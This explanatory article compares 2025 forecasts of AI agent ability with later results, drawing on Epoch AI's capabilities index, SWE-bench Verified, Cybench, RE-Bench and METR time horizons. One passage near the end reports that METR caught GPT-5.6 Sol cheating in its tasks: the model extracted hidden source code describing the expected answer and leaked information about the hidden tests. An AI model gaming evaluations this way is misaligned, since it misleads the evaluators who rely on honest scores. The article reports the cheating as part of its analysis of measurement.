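In late 2025, Epoch AI used the index to predict the horizons of three new models. Aigazine reported forecasts of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, based on a fit with an $R^2$ of 0.92. The same numbers appear in Dan (2025), *2025-12-14 Daily Ai News*, so the forecasts were made by 14 December.

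METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours. A correction in March lowered METR's recent values by up to 20%, so the true figure on METR's tasks was 1.6 to 2.1 times the forecast. METR had also changed its tasks in the meantime, which may account for some of the gap, and one model isn't enough to tell how large such errors usually are. But the forecast was too low, as it was for Opus 4.

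A later post by a statistical consultant, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, had an even better fit but is harder to check. It used Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes extra internal tests. The post took the index values from a published plot and matched them to METR's horizons with an $R^2$ above 0.99. It forecast 50% horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

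METR's longest task takes 30 hours, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so METR's tasks could not confirm or refute either number. The post therefore also predicted the length of task each model would complete 80% of the time, which METR could measure. These predictions were 2.6 hours for Opus 4.7 and 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview.

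Another problem with fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon is that it assumes going from 3 minutes to 30 takes the same improvement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. When they let difficulty vary flexibly with task length, it barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability can move a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

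If a fit uses mostly older models crossing this flat stretch, the line will be too steep and will overestimate later horizons. That is a reason to doubt a forecast of 40 hours, but it doesn't explain the error for Opus 4.5, whose forecast was too short.

### Why the correlations shrink among similar models

These strong fits seem to contradict APTBench, which found that ordinary tests correlated only weakly with agent scores. The choice of models explains much of the conflict. Ruan and colleagues' 27 chat models range from Dolly, which scored 26% on MMLU, to GPT-4, which scored 86%. METR's measurements range from a version of GPT-2 released in 2019 to the latest models. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations.

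Statisticians call the opposite effect *restriction of range*. Suppose that, in a wide group of models, ordinary scores $x$ and agent scores $y$ both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $r$. Then

$$y = r\,x + e$$

where the error $e$ has variance $1 - r^2$. (Both scores are measured from their averages.) Now take a narrower group in which the standard deviation of $x$ is only $u$, and assume that the slope and the error stay the same. The covariance of $x$ and $y$ is $r u^2$ and the variance of $y$ is $r^2u^2 + 1 - r^2$, so the new correlation is

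$$r_u = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{r^2u^2 + 1 - r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.90$ and $u = 0.2$, this is $0.18/\sqrt{0.2224}$, or about 0.38. The table gives other cases. It also shows the share of pairs that a forecast from $x$ would put in the wrong order if the scores follow bell curves.

| Spread of the ordinary scores | Correlation | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 14% |
| Half | 0.72 | 24% |
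| A fifth | 0.38 | 38% |
| A tenth | 0.20 | 44% |

The typical error of the forecast is the same in every row, but the differences between models shrink until they are much smaller than the error. The relation is therefore useful for estimating roughly how good the next generation will be, but almost worthless for choosing between this month's two best models.

The MMLU scores of Ruan's 27 models have a standard deviation of about 16 points. Six models in the APTBench comparison scored between 86 and 88, so their standard deviation can be little more than 1. Even if MMLU correlated at 0.90 with agent scores across the 27 models, the formula would give a correlation of at most about 0.14 among those six. With so few models, the observed correlation could easily be zero or negative.

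The best current models also have general scores that are close together. Epoch AI's index rises from 126 for GPT-4 to 162 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, but the differences between neighbouring leaders are much smaller. GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.1 (uncertainty range 153.0 to 157.2) and GPT-5.3 Codex scores 156.2 (153.7 to 159.7). These ranges overlap, so the index can't reliably show which model is better in general, let alone which is the better agent. Errors in the general scores weaken their correlation with agent scores further, because errors matter more when the real differences are small.

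Restriction of range may also help explain an odd result in Ho and colleagues' comparison. SWE-bench Verified resembles many of METR's tasks, yet it predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average would have (a negative $R^2$). The benchmark is recent, so the models tested on both it and METR's tasks are mainly recent, and a line fitted to a few similar models can easily predict the next ones badly.

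In Epoch AI's collection, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a coding test predicts another coding test only slightly better than a mathematics test does. One passage on Epoch AI's page swaps the 0.79 and 0.68 figures.

### What similar general ability leaves open

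The formula explains why an ordinary test may fail to rank similar models, but not why models with similar ordinary scores can differ so much as agents. The term $e$ covers everything the ordinary scores miss, including differences that aren't due to luck.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after removing general ability. The first component of the data behind the ECI accounts for about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. That share is smaller than Ruan and colleagues found, probably because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied and exclude any from before 2023.

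The second component separates skill at agent tasks from other strengths. Its largest positive weights are all for agent tests: The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and a test based on the game Factorio (0.33). Its weights are negative for two vision tests and the hardest level of FrontierMath. The five models that score highest on this component are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest, which include GPT-5 and o4-mini, are all from OpenAI.

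The signs of these weights may help explain the negative correlations in some small studies. Restriction of range can shrink a positive correlation towards zero but can't reverse it. However, when models have nearly equal general ability, the second component has more influence on their ranking, and on that component strength in agent work goes with weakness in mathematics. Ranking such models by a hard mathematics test might therefore predict their order on agent work worse than chance.

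This component is only borderline significant in Epoch AI's own test against random data. Many models also lack scores on many of the benchmarks, and the analysis fills each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. If those often come from the same company as the model with the missing score, the estimates could make that company's profile look more distinct than it is.

But other results also show models doing better or worse than their general capability predicts. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. METR measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's time horizon at 39 minutes, less than half of o3's, which surprised tdko "given how good the model is otherwise". The time horizons forecast from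 the index for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 were both too short.

The likely cause is training aimed at agent work. Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents, and Qin's model improved quickly at software repair after training on agent transcripts. Outsiders rarely know how much of this training a new model has had. They could include the developer as an input to the forecast, or adjust forecasts for each company's models to correct for past errors, but a company can change its priorities between models.

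Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one component explains so much. In a "deep" world, improving a single underlying ability improves performance everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Existing benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, but forecasts would be less safe in the contingent world. There, a company that put most of its effort into agents could produce an excellent agent with unremarkable exam scores, and a general index would underestimate it.

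## How did a 2025 forecast of agent scores compare with the results?

A capability index can predict an agent score only for a model that already exists. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues) used public information to forecast how well the best agent would score on each of three agent benchmarks in January 2026. The team came from MATS, a research training programme, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Two of its members had also tested the milestone method.

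### Six routes from a date to a score

Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores from either a model's release date or the computation used in its pre-training. They either predicted the score directly or first predicted the model's general ability and converted that into a score. They tried two measures of general ability, the first principal component that Ruan and colleagues had used and the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which makes six forecasting methods in total.

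Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

The route the team chose goes from date to rating to score:

$$R(t) = a + bt \qquad\qquad S(t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(R(t) - R_{50})\big)$$

Here $R(t)$ is the rating of the best model at time $t$, $a$ is the starting rating and $b$ is the rise per month. $S(t)$ is the agent score, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $R_{50}$ is the rating at which an agent scores 50%, and $\beta$ sets how steeply scores rise with ratings.

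Suppose the best rating today is 1280 and rises by 8 points a month, with $R_{50} = 1340$ and $\beta = 0.015$. These numbers are invented.

1. The best model is now 60 points below 1340. Since $0.015 \times (-60) = -0.9$, the S-curve gives a score of 29%.
2. In a year the best rating will be $1280 + 12 \times 8 = 1376$.
3. That is 36 points above 1340. Since $0.015 \times 36 = 0.54$, the predicted score is 63%.

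A straight line fed into an S-curve produces another S-curve, so the result has the same shape as a forecast made directly from the date. The extra step lets the forecast use more data. The team had SWE-bench Verified scores from its own simple scaffold for only 17 models, and few models lead the field at any one time. With two steps, the team could fit the trend in ratings separately and use models that never led the field to fit the curve from rating to score.

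### A backtest without agents

Pimpale and colleagues compared the routes in a backtest on 38 models and six tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results. The RMSE was 0.082, or 8.2 percentage points, for predictions through the principal component and 0.095 for predictions through the rating.

The team chose the rating anyway because it is easier to get. Ratings and release dates are public for most leading models, but developers often keep their training computation secret, and a principal component requires every model to have taken the same tests with comparable prompts. The principal component may also have had an unfair advantage in this backtest, since it summarises the same kind of ordinary tests that make up the leaderboard.

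The main weakness of the backtest is that none of its six tests has the model act as an agent. They cover things like mathematics, science questions and following instructions. The backtest suggests that a rating can predict exam scores to within about ten points, but the forecasts depended on the link between ratings and agent scores, which the backtest did not test.

### Two forecasts for each benchmark

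The team made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast used scores from a simple scaffold that the team had not optimised, and the high forecast used the best published scores. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 |
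|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none |

(The paper's list of contributions gives 55% and 85% for SWE-bench Verified instead.) RE-Bench has no high forecast because no high-elicitation scores were public.

No one, including Pimpale and colleagues, appears to have published a check of these forecasts. The comparisons below use scores from developers, leaderboards and other published summaries.

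### SWE-bench Verified: 23 points too low and 5 points too high

A fair check of the 54% forecast needs results that also come from a simple scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and no other tools. The SWE-bench team uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms, and *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) gives the results of one such run. Nearly all of the 88 entries in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) use the same scaffold.

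The table shows these results for five models released by January 2026, along with the figures in Anthropic's publications, which also quote competitors' scores.

| Model | SWE-bench team | Vals AI | Anthropic's publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 75.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 75.8% | 80.0% |
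| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8% | 70.0% | 77.2% |

The best models solved about 77% of tasks in a simple scaffold, so the low forecast was about 23 points too low, more than twice the typical error in the backtest. Anthropic had announced the 77.2% score for Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so the result doesn't depend on tests run after the deadline. Anthropic's scaffold had a command line, a file editor, and a short prompt with instructions for the model to use its tools often and write its own tests first. Scores had already passed the low forecast in July 2025, when the SWE-bench team reported that mini-SWE-agent had reached 65%.

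Some of the miss may come from the scaffold. Pimpale's team based its forecast on scores from its own scaffold, which may have been worse than mini-SWE-agent, and even two simple scaffolds can give quite different results. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for *SWE-bench Verified* in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent would show how much of the 23-point miss comes from the scaffold.

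The high forecast was much closer. The highest score a developer had published by January 2026 appears to be 82.0%, again for Sonnet 4.5. That is 5 points below the forecast. To reach 82.0%, Anthropic had the model attempt each task several times, discarded patches that broke the project's existing tests and used a scoring model to choose among the rest.

### When did the scores reach the forecast levels?

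Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that, with low elicitation, agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028. An S-curve through that point and the 54% predicted for January 2026 gives approximate dates for other scores. The next table compares these predicted dates with the release dates of models in Vals AI's results.

| Model | Released | Score in simple scaffold | When the low forecast reaches that score |
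|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | First half of 2025 | 54.4% | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 69.0% | August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 76.4% | January 2027 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 78.8% | February 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 95.0% | September 2028 |

(The dates in the last column are approximate, partly because the team calculated its 90% dates separately from its main forecasts.)

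From August 2025 to February 2026, the best models were about a year ahead of the forecast. A better scaffold could cause a steady lead, because it would raise every model's score without changing the rate of progress. But a scaffold used for all the models can't easily explain why the lead then grew to more than two years. Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.5 was greatest on long tasks. Of the 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour band, Opus 4.5 solved 40% and Fable 5 solved 93%.

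The high-elicitation forecast predicted a score of 90% in March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a highest score of 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Fable 5 came out in June and scored above 90% even in the simple scaffold. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 93.9% for the slightly earlier Claude Mythos, but the figure comes from a blog. The high-elicitation forecast was wrong by about three months at most, which is very good for a prediction made over a year ahead. The low-elicitation date was more than a year and a half too late.

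### Why the two forecasts failed in opposite directions

The team expected the best agents to score 33 points higher than agents in a simple scaffold by January 2026. Anthropic's more elaborate method raised Sonnet 4.5's score by only 4.8 points.

A model that already solves 77% of tasks has less room to improve than one that solves 33%, so it is fairer to compare *odds*, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The best public scaffold multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds by 3.3, while Anthropic's method multiplied Sonnet 4.5's by about 1.3. Anthropic's simple scaffold may have been unusually good, but even from the 70.0% baseline that Vals AI measured, Anthropic's method only doubles the odds.

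Other results also suggest that better scaffolds and prompts now add little on this benchmark. A longer prompt with instructions to explore the code and cover unusual cases raised Opus 4.6's score from 80.8% to 81.4%. In Vals AI's results, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent but 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The two products spent less than half as much per task, which may be why they did worse.

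Developers now train models to work as agents, so models may have learned to do some of what scaffolds used to do for them, such as looking for the cause of a bug before editing the code. If so, Pimpale's team was right about how good the best systems would be but did not expect plain models to catch up so quickly.

Scaffolds affect scores more on some other benchmarks than on SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic measured GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% with a standard scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's. On an internal search benchmark, Anthropic raised Opus 4.5's score from 74.8% to 87.0% by letting it direct several smaller models. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the scaffold effect will be small on a new agent benchmark.

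### Cybench: too slow at both levels

Cybench scores were low when the team made its forecasts. According to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026), GPT-4o once led with 12.5%, and the hardest tasks took expert human teams nearly 25 hours. TakeOverBench, which takes its scores from the Cybench leaderboard, lists 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025), 38% for Claude Opus 4 (May) and 55% for Sonnet 4.5 (September).

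*Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives Opus 4.5, released in November, a score of 89% with one attempt per task. That is 23 points above the high forecast. The low forecast of 55% looks very accurate against the leaderboard copy, but that copy omits Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.5's 89% score comes from 35 of the 40 tasks, because Anthropic could not run the other five on its systems. If the model had failed all five, it would have scored about 78% on the full set, still 12 points above the high forecast. Anthropic published the comparison after January 2026, but the model was available before then.

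The rise from 55% to 89% in two months is probably partly due to different test conditions. TakeOverBench does not list the scaffold used for its scores. Anthropic has also changed its method. For Sonnet 4.5, it used 37 tasks and counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. For Opus 4.6, it reported a score of about 100% with 30 attempts at each task. Allowing 30 attempts inflates the score, so it can't be compared with the forecast.

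Opus 4.6 also solved all 35 tasks with one attempt each, according to *Section 3*. The forecast date for reaching 90% was December 2026 with high elicitation (95% range April 2026 to April 2029) and June 2027 with low elicitation. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, two months before the high-elicitation range begins. However, it may not have reached 90%, because it would score 87.5% if it failed the other five tasks.

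Pimpale's team calculated its ranges by redrawing its data at random 10,000 times and refitting the curves each time. The ranges show how much a forecast depends on which models happen to be in the data. They don't account for changes in how developers train models, so they are likely to be too narrow when such changes occur.

### RE-Bench

An RE-Bench score of 1.0 matches the expert baseline. The team predicted a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and 1.0 for around December 2026, with a 95% range for the latter date from August 2025 to May 2033. Scores for software repair and hacking don't show whether the 0.73 prediction was right, and December 2026 has not arrived yet.

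The range for 1.0 covers nearly eight years, so few plausible outcomes would contradict it. A safety team could hardly plan around it.

A fair check of the 0.73 forecast for RE-Bench would need a model from January 2026 in a scaffold as simple as METR's, since METR had put little effort into elicitation. The scaffold may matter more on RE-Bench than on SWE-bench Verified. On one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well in an experimental scaffold as in the standard one. If RE-Bench is similar, the same model could score well below or well above the forecast, depending on the scaffold.

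### Was the trend wrong, or the link?

A two-step forecast can fail because the trend in ratings is wrong or because the curve that converts ratings to agent scores is wrong. In the invented example, the forecast for next year was 63%. Suppose the best agent scores 80%, which corresponds to a rating of 1432 on the forecaster's curve.

| Best rating after a year | Score from the curve | Error from the trend | Error from the link |
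|---|---|---|---|
| 1376, as forecast | 63% | 0 points | 17 points |
| 1400 | 71% | 8 points | 9 points |
| 1432 | 80% | 17 points | 0 points |

A researcher could split the real errors this way by putting the top Chatbot Arena rating of January 2026 into the team's fitted curves. But the SWE-bench Verified results already show that the rating trend can't be the only source of error. Both forecasts use the same predicted rating, so if ratings had risen faster than expected and both curves were right, both forecasts would have been too low. The low forecast was too low but the high one was too high, so at least one curve must have been wrong.

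The 82.0% used in this argument was the best score published by January 2026, but not necessarily the best achievable. Developers may have put less work into elaborate scaffolds once simple ones did so well. With more work, the score might have passed 87%, and a faster rise in ratings could then explain more of the error.

The link may also underestimate the best agent. The curve from rating to score describes a typical model with a given rating, but the best agent often does better than its rating suggests. People who vote on Chatbot Arena also compare replies, not completed software repairs, so training on agent transcripts could make a model much better at fixing bugs without winning it many more votes. Epoch AI's finding that Claude models are unusually strong at agent work for their general ability is consistent with this.

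On Cybench, both forecasts were too low, which fits a faster rise in ratings, a faulty link or both.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative. Nearly all the models in their data had improved mainly through more pre-training, and developers were starting to rely more on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason for longer before they answer. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the high scores on SWE-bench Verified, at least for Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, the model scored 80.9% without extended thinking and 80.6% with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens. Better training is a more likely cause, and a model's release date and chat rating are weak indicators of how much of that training was aimed at agent work.

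## Has the trend in the length of tasks that agents complete held?

A time horizon has no upper limit, so if it doubles at a steady rate, anyone can extend the trend years ahead using only the doubling time. A score on SWE-bench Verified can't go above 100%, so a forecaster also has to guess when progress will flatten out.

### From timed people to a horizon

METR times people who have about five years of relevant experience on average. It sets each task's length to the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. An agent attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits its S-curve of success against the logarithm of task length, giving less weight to tasks that have many similar tasks in the suite. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success.

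The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. For 80% it is

$$h_{80} = h_{50}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. In March 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours for 50% success, and its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, so $\beta$ is about 0.6. That is a gentle slope. It implies 91% success on 15-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks, which are the longest METR has. Much of the lower half of the curve therefore lies beyond any task METR could test.

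A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person new to the project 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so they don't work alone for that long. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

### Extending the 2025 trend

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against models' release dates. The first version of their paper, in March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months. A later revision, which includes o3, gives 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240.

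Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's current tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 273 days later. At the 207-day rate, the horizon should by then have been

$$60 \times 2^{273/207} \approx 150 \text{ minutes}$$

METR (2026) measured 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. The forecast was less than half that and fell just below the range. It was also nearly the same as the 2.6 hours that Epoch AI predicted for Opus 4.5 from its capabilities index.

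This calculation uses a single model, whereas METR's fitted line runs through all the models and would start from a different value in February 2025. But one of the paper's main authors also reported fast growth, writing in a January 2026 note for METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication. At the old rate, they would have grown 2.5-fold.

METR's change of tasks in the meantime doesn't explain the miss. On the original tasks, the horizon went from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 289 for Opus 4.5, almost the same growth as on the new ones. But the range for Opus 4.5 was much wider on the original tasks, at 110 to 1,268 minutes, and it includes the old trend's forecast of 140.

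Kwa and colleagues had also reported a faster trend, a doubling every 143 days, for models from 2024 alone. Both trends in the table start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, and all figures are in hours.

| Model | Released | Forecast, doubling every 207 days | Forecast, doubling every 143 days | METR's estimate and range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 (1.0–2.8) |
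| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 12.0 (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.9 | 7.2 | at least 16 (8.5–55) |

(The range for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the figures for Mythos Preview from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.)

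The 207-day forecast is below METR's range for four of the five models. These misses are not independent, because METR tested every model on largely the same tasks, and if those tasks happen to be easy for agents, all the models' horizons will be higher. The faster trend stayed within the range until Mythos Preview.

The starting point is a bigger source of doubt. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four. The S-curve is too gradual to match such a sudden drop, so it crosses 50% at about an hour. Only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours. If the model's real horizon was closer to two hours, the 207-day trend gives 5.0 hours for Opus 4.5, which is close to METR's estimate. But it gives 6.4 hours for Opus 4.6, still only about half of METR's estimate.

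### Did the trend bend?

In January 2026, METR published new time horizons for 14 models, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time depends heavily on when the measured period starts.

| Models included | Doubling time in days, original tasks | Doubling time in days, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

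A doubling every 197 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. (The figure of 197 days uses the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.)

Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the new tasks. When METR changed the suite, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A forecaster who used the 165-day doubling time in 2025 would have seen it shrink by a fifth even if no model had improved.

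Kwa and colleagues had seen signs of faster growth from the start. They wrote in their abstract that the trend may have accelerated since 2024, and o3 lay above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain ($p = 0.006$). They calculated that, on the 2024–2025 trend, agents had an even chance of reaching one-month tasks by some point in 2027. This faster trend forecast the following year reasonably well, but they had little confidence in it because it rested on only seven frontier models, and they used the long-run line for their main forecast.

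Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. This weakens the case for a bend in 2024. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed 30 minutes by the following February, so some of the growth behind the 89-day figure required only a small gain in ability. The flat stretch doesn't explain the growth after February 2025, which all took place above it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the doubling time was about 113 days.

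METR still describes the whole series as exponential because an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that shoots up towards infinity at some date). That fit is weak evidence about growth since then. A lasting change to faster growth, a temporary burst and growth that keeps accelerating would all look similar over a year and a half. If reinforcement learning caused the faster growth, for example, growth could slow again once it takes up a large share of developers' computing budgets.

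Evidence from outside the time-horizon tasks also points to faster progress, at least at one company. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes a METR investigation of Anthropic. In that investigation, the company's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8).

### A correction that cut recent horizons

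The March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, fixed a mistake in METR's curve fitting. Its program had added a penalty to the fit,

$$\text{fit} = C \cdot \text{log-likelihood} - \sum \beta^2$$

with $C = 10$. The penalty made steep curves costly, so every fitted curve came out slightly too shallow. For a strong model, whose 50% point lies near the long end of the suite, a shallower curve crosses 50% later. For weak models the effect ran the other way. The mistake therefore also made the trend look steeper than it was.

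A full 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's figure from 320 minutes to 256. That is still far above the forecast of 150, although the forecast might then fall just inside the range.

Even the corrected curve can give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks make the logistic curve shallower, and without them it could fall more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

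The choice of tasks matters just as much. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by almost five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 scored 100% on two tasks on which Opus 4.5 had scored 0% and 25%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Even so, it is worrying that the result depends so heavily on a handful of tasks.

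The human completion times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In its own analysis, about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example from HCAST, the largest of the three task collections in METR's suite. METR listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

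These problems affect the size of the estimated horizon more than the direction of the forecast's error. METR's lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6, which uses only private tasks and adjusts for noise in the human times, is 5 hours 9 minutes. If the horizon grew from 60 minutes to that figure in just under a year, it still doubled about every 146 days.

Doubling times are more robust because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor $c$ only moves the line up or down:

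$$\log(c\,h) = \log c + \log h$$

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. The trend would still hold if those people's speed relative to a typical professional was the same on short and long tasks, but not if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

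### Beyond the end of the task suite

Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR could say only "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview. Forecasts of 20 and 50 hours would both fit that result.

Cheating made the results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

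Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these runs. The lowest is slightly below Opus 4.6's horizon from four months earlier, which would suggest that progress had stalled. The highest is more than 22 times Opus 4.6's. All three are well above the five hours that the 207-day trend gives for June 2026, but they can't show which of the faster trends is right.

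In November 2026, METR published a new chart that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 110 days.

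This allows a rough check of METR's January doubling times. Astra came out in September 2026, 283 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, the long-run doubling time of 197 days gives 14 hours for Astra. The rate since 2023 gives 24 hours, and the rate since 2024 gives 49. Astra's horizon was "about a work week", or roughly 40 hours, so the fastest rate came closest. If Opus 4.5's horizon is cut by the full 20%, the fastest rate gives 39 hours. The match is partly luck, since METR had changed its tasks again and "about a work week" is not a precise measurement. But the long-run trend's forecast was too low by a factor of nearly three after less than ten months.

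### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a 2025 study of other domains, including computer use and web tasks, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Agents that operated a computer through its screen improved at a similar pace to agents that wrote code but had far shorter horizons. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A forecaster could reasonably use the same doubling time for a new domain but would need to measure the starting horizon there.

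Even within software, the rate depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks over the same period. They suspect that the people who estimated the times for SWE-bench underestimated how long its easiest issues take, which would make weaker models' horizons look too short and the growth look too fast.

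Tasks without a clear right answer are a harder test. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those where the environment changes or a resource is limited, than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. For the November update, models also had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

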